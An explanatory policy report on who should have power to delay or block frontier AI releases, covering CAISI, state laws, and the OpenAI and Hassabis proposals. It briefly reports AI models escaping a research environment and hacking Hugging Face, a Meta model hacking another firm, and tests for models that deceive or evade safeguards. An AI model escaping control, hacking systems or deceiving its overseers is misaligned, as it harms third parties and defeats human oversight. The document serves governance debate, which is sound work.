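# Who should have the power to stop the release of frontier AI models

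## What it means to control a release, and who does so now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build such models, led by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Releasing a model usually means giving customers access through an app or a paid API, which the company can later shut off. Some developers instead publish the model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and no one can recall. In the summer of 2026, the United States government intervened twice to restrict or delay American frontier models. In the same few weeks, the heads of the three leading developers published rival plans for outside review, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared.

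Suppose a company has finished a model and the product team wants to launch it next week. The company's own tests suggest that the model can find and exploit holes in widely used software, and that the safeguards stop most, but not all, attempts to misuse this ability. Who can say no, on what grounds, and what happens if the company launches anyway? The last question matters most, because a refusal is only advice if the company can ignore it without consequence. A release gate is any point at which someone other than the product team can delay, restrict, refuse or reverse a release. The gatekeeper may be an internal safety committee or a government department.

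### Five separate jobs

Keeping a product off the market involves several jobs, which people arguing about AI tend to assign to a single imagined body. The first is writing a standard, which sets out what the product must do or how to measure it. The next two are testing the product against that standard and certifying the result, which means vouching for it to outsiders. The last two are deciding whether the product goes on sale and enforcing that decision when the seller disagrees.

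Several organizations divide these jobs when a toaster is sold in the United States. UL Standards & Engagement, a non-profit, publishes the usual safety standard. The manufacturer sends its toaster to a commercial laboratory, which may belong to UL's business arm or to a competitor such as Intertek, and either laboratory tests it against the same standard. A certifier, often the same firm as the laboratory, then licenses a certification mark for the label. The manufacturer decides whether to launch the toaster, and retailers decide whether to stock it. If the toaster starts fires, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency that had no role in certifying it, can order a recall or ask a court to halt sales.

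Measuring how well a frontier model writes malware takes engineers and computing power. Deciding how much of that ability is too much to release takes a judgement about what risk the public should bear and for what benefit, which test scores can't settle. A large oversight system can easily omit this judgement. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) criticises two federal proposals for providing for auditors, reports and emergency orders without requiring anyone to decide, before launch, whether a given model should be blocked.

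### Where a standard gets its force

An ordinary standards organisation only writes standards. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization in Geneva, publishes documents on which national bodies have agreed. It does not certify anyone or take action against firms that ignore its documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement laboratory without general powers over companies, though its role is easier to misread because it belongs to the Commerce Department and its publications look official. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the home of its AI testing office, describes the standards it helps industry develop as "voluntary".

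A private document must get its binding force from outside, most plainly from law. When a legislature or regulator makes compliance a condition of sale or use, the document binds even people who had no part in writing it. American workplace rules, for example, let employers use much electrical equipment only if a recognised laboratory has approved it.

Contracts and purchasing rules can have a similar effect without a statute. No federal law requires a household toaster to carry a safety mark, but a large retailer that refuses to stock unmarked toasters closes much of the market to them. Governments are large buyers too. NIST lists an agreement under which its AI office helps the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement for USAi, a platform for government users. A model that did badly in those evaluations might lose federal customers but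 stay on sale to everyone else. A cloud provider's refusal to host uncertified models would be a stronger constraint, at least on developers without their own data centres.

Liability, backed by insurance, is another way to control a release. When a product injures someone, a court may ask whether the maker followed the recognised standard. If the maker did not, an insurer that expects to pay the damages may charge more or refuse cover. UL began in the 1890s as a laboratory with money from fire insurers. The weakness of this route as a gate for AI is that a lawsuit normally requires an injury, and compensation would be a poor substitute for preventing the harms that people most want a gate to stop.

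### The developer decides

No American statute in force in December 2026 sets up a regular procedure for an official to approve a frontier model before release. The developer decides under its own safety policy, which typically names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and commits the company to particular safeguards before it releases a model that crosses one. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that in late September President Trump said he believed "there should be tremendous self-regulation" and named the Justice Department and the FBI as the bodies to deal with wrongdoing.

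A company can rewrite its own policy, so a threshold in that policy holds only as long as the company wants it to. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accuses each of the three leading developers of having backed away from or worked around its safety commitments over two years. The group campaigns for stricter law, and the paper gives no specific incidents to support the accusation, but company-set thresholds have this weakness whether or not the accusation is true.

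Washington still had some power over releases. In June 2026 the administration used an export-control directive against Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own. ARI calls the outcome a de facto licensing scheme, and Sexton writes that a standing government veto over releases "is already the status quo". Both want a statutory procedure to replace it. For now, companies decide what to release, and the federal government intervenes occasionally and in ways that are hard to predict.

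### CAISI: a tester without a vote

The federal office that knows most about unreleased models has no formal say in whether they are released. The Biden administration set it up inside NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* is about the closest thing it has to a charter. Congress has not written the office's duties into law, so another secretary could change them in the same way. On September 29, 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the office's website now uses the name CAISSI. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the history of that campaign. Nearly everything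 written about the office before October uses CAISI.

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier partnerships. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what a model can do if its safeguards fail. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. The announcement doesn't mention any duty for developers to wait for results or act on them, and it lists "driving voluntary product improvements" as one purpose. Sexton points out that developers can also withdraw from the arrangement.

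CAISI tests models and writes some of the standards, but others decide how much its findings matter. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took the model offline in June 2026, and that this work had little influence on the decision. The article also describes other signs of CAISI's weak position. In April, the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. A report of this led Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, to write to two White House officials in a letter dated June 26 (Budd 2026). The halt was not permanent for all assessments, since NIST's list of CAISI's work now includes an item on GLM-5.3, which the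 Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

The office is also small. In a May analysis, IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated its funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and a share of a $10 million loan that covers two years from a federal technology fund. Sexton's $15 million figure comes from this estimate. The president requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the office would cost $26 million, and that all the tasks the administration has assigned to it would cost $84 million a year. Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff and almost six times the money. The White House's own science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop 2026).

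More money would buy better tests but would not change the legal position. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either. Yet according to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none that CAISI found. A tester with no power to block a release can evidently still influence it, provided that the tester finds real faults and the developer is willing to fix them.

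A separate federal scheme, which tests models only for hacking ability, is also voluntary. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the White House settled the scheme's details on August 3 but did not explain how it would report results or which measures it would use. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the administration had still not released the text.

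### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI models, but Congress has not. The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They aim to reduce "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

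| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Company must file a disclosure statement to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed yearly |
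| Maximum penalty for breach of the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The central duty is to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. This phrase, from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian text, recurs in the other two laws, and it leaves the decision to the developer. Under the state laws, a large developer that departs from its own framework risks a penalty. This is an odd way for a standard to gain legal force, since the regulated company writes it. The company may also amend the framework, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. The report on a new model's risks is due "before, or concurrently with"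 deployment, so the developer need not publish it before releasing the model.

Illinois goes furthest in requiring independent checks on developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars developers from tying the auditor's fee to the outcome. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's safety-framework section. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the audit covers only compliance, an auditor could find that a developer had fully followed a weak framework. The act gives the auditor no power to stop a model's release, whatever the audit finds.

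The main provisions of the three states' laws give no official the power to stop a release because a model is dangerous. California's law mentions injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. New York and Illinois come closer, with a rule that no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The rule resembles a licensing requirement, but the listed contents of the statement are the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The Illinois penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for a firm that by definition takes in more than $500 million.

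New York's law is slightly less clear. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires the statement to contain whatever information the responsible office, a new one in the Department of Financial Services, prescribes. That office can make rules, so it could presumably require more than addresses. Turning the filing into a safety approval would go much further, and the act's history weighs against it. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 forbade deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version replaced that text and moved closer to California's approach. A state attorney general might still try the general statutes against unlawful business practices, under which courts can issue injunctions, but such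 a case would most likely depend on a missing document or a broken promise.

The companies have been comfortable with this arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, and it passed with only five votes against across both chambers. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, praises the three laws as the makings of a national standard and adds that states should not be left to manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. He wants the federal government, with a stronger CAISI, to lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

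### Events of 2026

- March 27: New York's governor signs the final RAISE Act.
- May 5: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2: President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI and security, which leads to the voluntary cyber tests.
- June 12: An export-control directive forces Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days.
- June: The administration asks OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6, and later approves its release.
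- July: Illinois's governor signs SB 315.
- July 14: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight.
- July 23: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, still a bill in December.
- August 3: The White House completes its voluntary testing framework and does not publish it.
- September 29: An executive order replaces "AI" with "SI" in federal usage.
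- By December: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body with the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

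## The view that the release decision should stay with developers

Two groups want developers to keep the final say over releases. The first opposes any required review, even by an industry-run body. The second supports required testing but would not let the testers stop a release. OpenAI took this position in June 2026, when it asked Congress to make government testing compulsory for the most capable models. Under either approach, the public would depend on companies to hold back dangerous models voluntarily.

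### The case against any required review

The best-known opponent of taking the release decision away from developers is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still advises the president on technology. Semafor reported that in May he, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, persuaded the White House to postpone an executive order on powerful new models, although the draft created no licensing regime. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks later said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." He does acknowledge some dangers, and described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon" in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

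David Sacks's main worry is China. On July 16 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks complained the next day that America was "tying itself in knots" with data-centre bans and a push for federal agencies to pre-approve releases. He wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". In August he called the regulator he feared "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. In a post discussed in Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (2026), he wrote that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval".

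Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's August 10 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership, because rivals copy innovations within months and even a two-month lead is very valuable. Delay also costs developers money. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* explains that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay leaves them less time to do so.

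Nobody has shown how much delaying releases would weaken American leadership. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* points out that no public analysis weighs the harm of a month's delay against its benefits. Chinese open models are only months behind the best American ones, so routinely waiting a month would give up a significant part of that lead. But testing need not add a month. Zuckerberg, who objects to a fixed timetable for every model, still wants developers to give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and to provide engineers to help it repair weak systems before launch. He also accepts that when American labs have a longer lead, taking more time over new risks "may lead to safer solutions". Early access would answer much of the complaint about speed, though evaluators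 would still need to see the finished model because developers add some safeguards late.

Mark Zuckerberg said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that he is "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks that others raise. In a 6,500-word essay, he imagines one person with a superintelligent hacking tool who could break into almost any system. He argues that if everybody had the tool, people would use it to find and fix the holes, and every system would end up safer than it is today. That may be true eventually, but in the first weeks after a release, a hospital would have to install every fix, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired hole. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

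Zuckerberg is less sure about biological weapons. He writes that there are few precedents to go by and that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge. But Meta intends to publish weights again, and a developer cannot adjust weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, as it could with a model that it hosts.

Sacks uses the same fact to argue against review. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reported that he called the proposed standards body a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", referring to the industry-funded regulator of American brokerage firms. He expects an AI version to begin with voluntary standards and tests, which the government would later write into law. Regulators would then demand the same safeguards of open and closed models. Developers of open models could not comply, because they cannot monitor users or withdraw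 a released model, so open models would disappear. Each of these steps is possible, but none is inevitable. Regulators could instead ask open developers for stronger evidence about a model's abilities and drop the demand for monitoring. And if nobody can withdraw an open model, it can only be stopped before release, which is a fairly good reason to review it then.

Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, using fear to win rules that only large firms can afford. He also thinks FINRA mainly protects big banks from start-ups, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of his podcast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in August that the company favours rules that exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, and models below the frontier. A start-up that trained its first frontier model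 would lose this protection and face the full cost of compliance. But a firm that can pay for such a training run can also pay for tests, so a long wait for testing would probably hurt it more than the fee.

The opponents' best argument is that officials could use an approval power for political ends. Cato Institute (2026) warned that they would probably use it to punish companies out of political favour, and that the temptation is greater when the product generates speech. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cites China as an example. Chinese regulators began with a light registry of algorithms that applied after deployment. Over time, they turned it into a licensing system, withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology.

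American events since June support the fear of government control over releases, but not the idea that Congress can prevent it by declining to legislate. The Next Web (2026) reported that after the administration restricted releases without any approval statute, an association that represents leading AI companies asked for "a formal process", and advisers said firms were too frightened of retaliation to press the White House for clarity. Even if Congress doesn't create a gatekeeper, the administration may act as one, with fewer rules.

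Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure instead of review. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove negligence. This gives developers a stronger incentive to be careful, but compensation still comes after the injury. Sacks has also suggested a body like the Motion Picture Association, whose voluntary American film ratings, he argues, prevented more intrusive government action. Those ratings tell viewers what is in a film, but a studio can release a film with any rating or none.

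Zuckerberg's influence on the government's choice is harder to establish. In mid-August he discussed the proposed standards body with President Trump by phone, according to a Politico report summarised by The Next Web. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person familiar with the call said that he did not ask Trump to change his position and only wanted appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach. Meta declined to comment. In October the White House and some of the leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation.

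### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI starts from a premise that Sacks would reject. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, the company argues that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. It would still leave each release to the developer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Congress makes CAISI permanent. It also gives the office money, faster hiring and access to classified computers.
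2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the law requires the most capable models to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI examines what the model can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Thresholds determine when a later version needs a fresh evaluation.
3. CAISI recommends mitigations. Its role is "not to approve or block deployments".
4. The developer decides whether to release the model. It publishes the findings and an account of how it responded.
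5. CAISI works to a deadline set in statute. If it runs out of time for lack of staff, hardware or anything similar, the developer may release the model "without penalty".

OpenAI doesn't propose a length for the deadline or say who would declare CAISI ready. The second omission matters more, because CAISI is a small office and the duty in step 2 begins only when somebody decides that it has grown enough.

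Congress would also override state laws that address the same frontier risks, and federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. The purchasing rule would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate. Read literally, though, it requires only that a model be evaluated, so a model with an alarming result could qualify. A model released after a missed deadline would presumably stay off government systems until a recognised evaluator had examined it.

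### The criticism, and what OpenAI could reply

Two weeks later the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint. Khan criticizes steps 3 and 5 most sharply, calling an evaluator that cannot withhold permission "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system to find its faults.) Disclosure and later liability would discipline developers well enough over most risks, but would do little about a catastrophe, since neither can undo one. The deadline adds to the problem because the rule constrains developers least when CAISI is busiest. Khan would fund CAISI in proportion to its workload or replace the automatic permission to release with a time-limited extension.

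The remaining objections concern parts that Congress would still have to build.

| Provision | Khan's objection |
|---|---|
| Public safety frameworks and reports | The developer writes the report and chooses the redactions. A regulator needs a confidential full copy to check them. |
| Yearly independent audit | The developer hires and pays the auditor, and hardly any qualified auditors exist. |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | The term has no definition, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot observe incidents after release. |
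| Whistleblower protection | Good legal templates exist, but the protection depends on "severe risk", another undefined term. |
| Liability for severe harms | Congress must still settle the standard of care, who may sue and whether compliance is a defence. |
| Test methods developed with industry | Companies could shape the definition of danger even if CAISI formally writes it. |
| Override of state laws | State duties could lapse years before the federal tests work. |

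Khan also questions the plan for CAISI to certify private assessors. Governments use such schemes when they have too many assessments to do themselves. There are about five frontier developers, so CAISI could assess them itself, probably sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

OpenAI can fairly answer the complaint that the blueprint's details are unfinished, because it describes the blueprint as guiding principles and asks Congress to add responsibilities gradually, along with the staff and money to carry them out. Its answer on state law is weaker. OpenAI wants federal law to override state law "with this comprehensive federal framework in place" but doesn't say whether the tests must be working by then. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is operating.

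OpenAI could defend the lack of a veto on principle, and Khan partly concedes the point, calling the wish to avoid a single government censor a legitimate liberal value. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, made a related argument in a comment collected in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He argued that testing is less likely to turn into a licensing requirement if a civilian agency does it mostly in the open than under the classified process in the June executive order. A deadline serves the same purpose, since an agency that can delay indefinitely can block a model without ever giving a reason. OpenAI could also point to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no veto but still finds faults that developers report. These arguments don't require automatic approval, though, since an agency allowed one extension, fixed in advance, still couldn't delay forever.

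The blogger thezvi expects that if an evaluation came back truly alarming, national security officials would act whether or not they had specific authority, and the leading labs would go along. The administration's conduct in June makes that easy to believe. But it is an awkward defence of the blueprint, because the government would still block the worst models, and would do so outside the procedure that OpenAI designed, with no deadline and no duty to publish anything.

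### Whether developers hold back unaided

Anthropic provides the best evidence that developers will restrict dangerous models on their own. In spring 2026 it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, out of concern that attackers would use it against critical infrastructure. No law required this, and Fortune (2026) described the limit as voluntary. The company gave up sales that a general release would have brought.

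In June, however, officials reportedly asked Anthropic to delay its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company refused. The government then forced the models offline. The two episodes are consistent, since Anthropic held back when its own staff thought the risk too high and went ahead when the worry came from outside the company. It may have been right in June. But voluntary restraint cannot settle a disagreement between a developer and outsiders about how dangerous a model is, and those are the cases in which outside power to stop a release would matter.

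In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, Kahn reported, and in mid-August some of its largest runs were still on hold while it built stricter test environments and set up closer monitoring. It also judged that an unreleased model called Astra, which it said took no part in the attack, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. The company's policy worked roughly as intended, but OpenAI also decided for itself when the risk was low enough, and by December it was selling models under the Astra name.

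The largest voluntary hold came on November 30, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had introduced Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so the pause on releases may do it little harm at first. Anthropic will also decide for itself when the filters are good enough. One developer's restraint does little when its rivals keep going. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

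Long voluntary holds look unlikely on Zuckerberg's own premise that a two-month lead is very valuable. A company that waits two months alone would give up that lead, and its shareholders would notice. Zuckerberg is also suspicious of holds themselves. His essay describes the most dangerous scenario for human control over AI as one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even for responsible reasons. A restricted release like that of Mythos Preview comes close to this scenario.

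Yet Zuckerberg doesn't think a chief executive should decide alone. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them, and he would like an industry-wide version. This check is limited because he controls most of the shareholder votes that elect those directors.

### OpenAI's move from disclosure to conditions

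OpenAI was never as hostile to oversight as Sacks. According to Semafor's source, OpenAI supported the draft order that Sacks helped to stop in May. Two weeks after the blueprint, OpenAI's Chris Lehane described a forum of democratic countries, led by the United States, that might agree on safety standards. He told reporters that such standards could help secure continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

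*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September the three companies were planning a body modelled on FINRA. By then Sacks, quoted by Constantin, was telling OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process or a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He told them the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". That advice was hard to follow, because antitrust law polices agreements between competitors to hold back a product.

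On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such an agreement. Labs would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A developer that reached a limit would have to stop until it showed that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). In June, by contrast, OpenAI had wanted a developer with an alarming test result to publish it and then decide what to do.

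The limits need a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each next token, a word or piece of a word. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would score 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Lower scores mean better prediction. The score is attractive because developers can calculate it with little computation and it has tended to fall as models improve.

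Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate. He doubts that perplexity is a sound basis for a cap, arguing that it misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. A cap would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success or failure at tasks and can become much more capable without predicting text any better.

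Even with a better measure, somebody would still have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. If the labs judge one another, each has a commercial interest in delaying its rivals and, before long, in being judged leniently by them. A lab that stays out of the agreement faces no limit.

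## The view that an industry-funded standards body should decide

If the law required AI models to pass a common test run by a separate body before sale, no lab could stay outside the safety agreement and rivals could not go easy on one another. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a standards body along these lines. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he describes companies and countries racing ahead of anyone's understanding of what they are building.

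### What Hassabis proposed

The industry would provide most of the money, which would have to be enough to hire leading researchers and run large-scale tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

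The body would pick benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and revise them as models improved. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The rules could cover both American and foreign models, whether open-weight or closed. Models below the thresholds, which Hassabis expects to include those of start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He also expects companies to want the "Frontier Lab" label that comes with a qualifying model. The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their systems against intruders, vet key staff and fund safety research properly.

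At first, labs would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test for hacking ability and biological threats, and would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security was at stake. It would also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

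Labs would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret from developers, because a company that knows the tests can train a model to do well on them without making it safer. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter initially. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier labs.

The essay is a sketch that leaves out most of the legal detail. Hassabis does not name the federal overseer or explain who would declare the tests robust enough to become compulsory. He gives no pass mark, no route of appeal and no rule for a review that is unfinished after 30 days. He mentions the slowdown in a single clause and does not say what would trigger or end it. The voluntary stage would also be easy to satisfy. Because "up to 30 days" is a maximum, a lab could hand over its model two days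 before launch.

### The case for letting the industry pay

The practical argument is that a government body would struggle to pay AI engineers' salaries. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. CAISI's entire 2026 budget, about $15 million, would cover fifteen such engineers and leave nothing for computers. A private body could pay market rates and would not depend on Congress for money each year, an advantage that the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* also stresses.

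Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government agency the same freedom, but he doubts that it ever will, because Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn $1 million. In finance and electricity, it has turned to self-regulatory organisations instead. Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would therefore also raise money for the tests from the use of foreign and open-weight models on American computers, and no single developer could threaten the body's budget by withholding its fee.

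An industry body could also act faster than a federal agency. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and defend the result in court, and developers may release several new models in that time. Engineers at an industry body could change a test within weeks. But Thomas points out that, without outside pressure, the body's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He proposes letting a government supervisor demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response is inadequate. The industry body's speed would therefore depend partly on whether the supervisor is competent enough to make this threat believable.

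A common rule would also help because voluntary restraint fails when each lab gains customers by going ahead, even if all of them would rather everyone waited. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. Experts told Fortune (2026) that labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A compulsory test removes the reward for being first to release a model that fails, and gives every lab a reason to want its competitors tested properly.

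Thomas also argues that a private non-profit would be better protected from political control. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he writes, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will but could not remove a private non-profit's board. This protection is partial, since the president would still control the agency that approved the body's rules.

### Where FINRA gets its power

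The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to a registered association, usually FINRA, so a broker that dislikes FINRA's rules cannot just leave. A firm that FINRA expels may lose its business. Without the membership requirement, expulsion would be only an inconvenience, and the firms most in need of discipline would be the first to leave.

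The SEC provides the rest of FINRA's authority. FINRA drafts its own rules, but they generally need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. A member that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. These controls limit FINRA's power but also make it tolerable, because a public authority can review each private decision that could put a firm out of business. Courts have become more demanding about this oversight, and some have questioned how far a private body may act before the government reviews its decision.

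Federal supervision of the securities industry's self-regulators, including FINRA's predecessor, tightened over several decades. According to the Cato Institute, the 1934 act left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said that the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Maloney Act extended this arrangement to trading outside the exchanges and eventually led to FINRA's predecessor. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review disciplinary decisions, change the private bodies' rules and enforce the law directly. An AI standards body might well change in the same way, from a self-regulator to something closer to a federal agency.

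The comparison with FINRA is also imperfect because FINRA mostly supervises how thousands of firms behave, through licences, inspections and penalties. It does not approve each share or bond before a broker may sell it. Hassabis's body would judge individual products from a handful of companies. One decision could cost a company billions of dollars, so the body would need at least as much legal backing as FINRA has.

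### How the federal plan became SAFA

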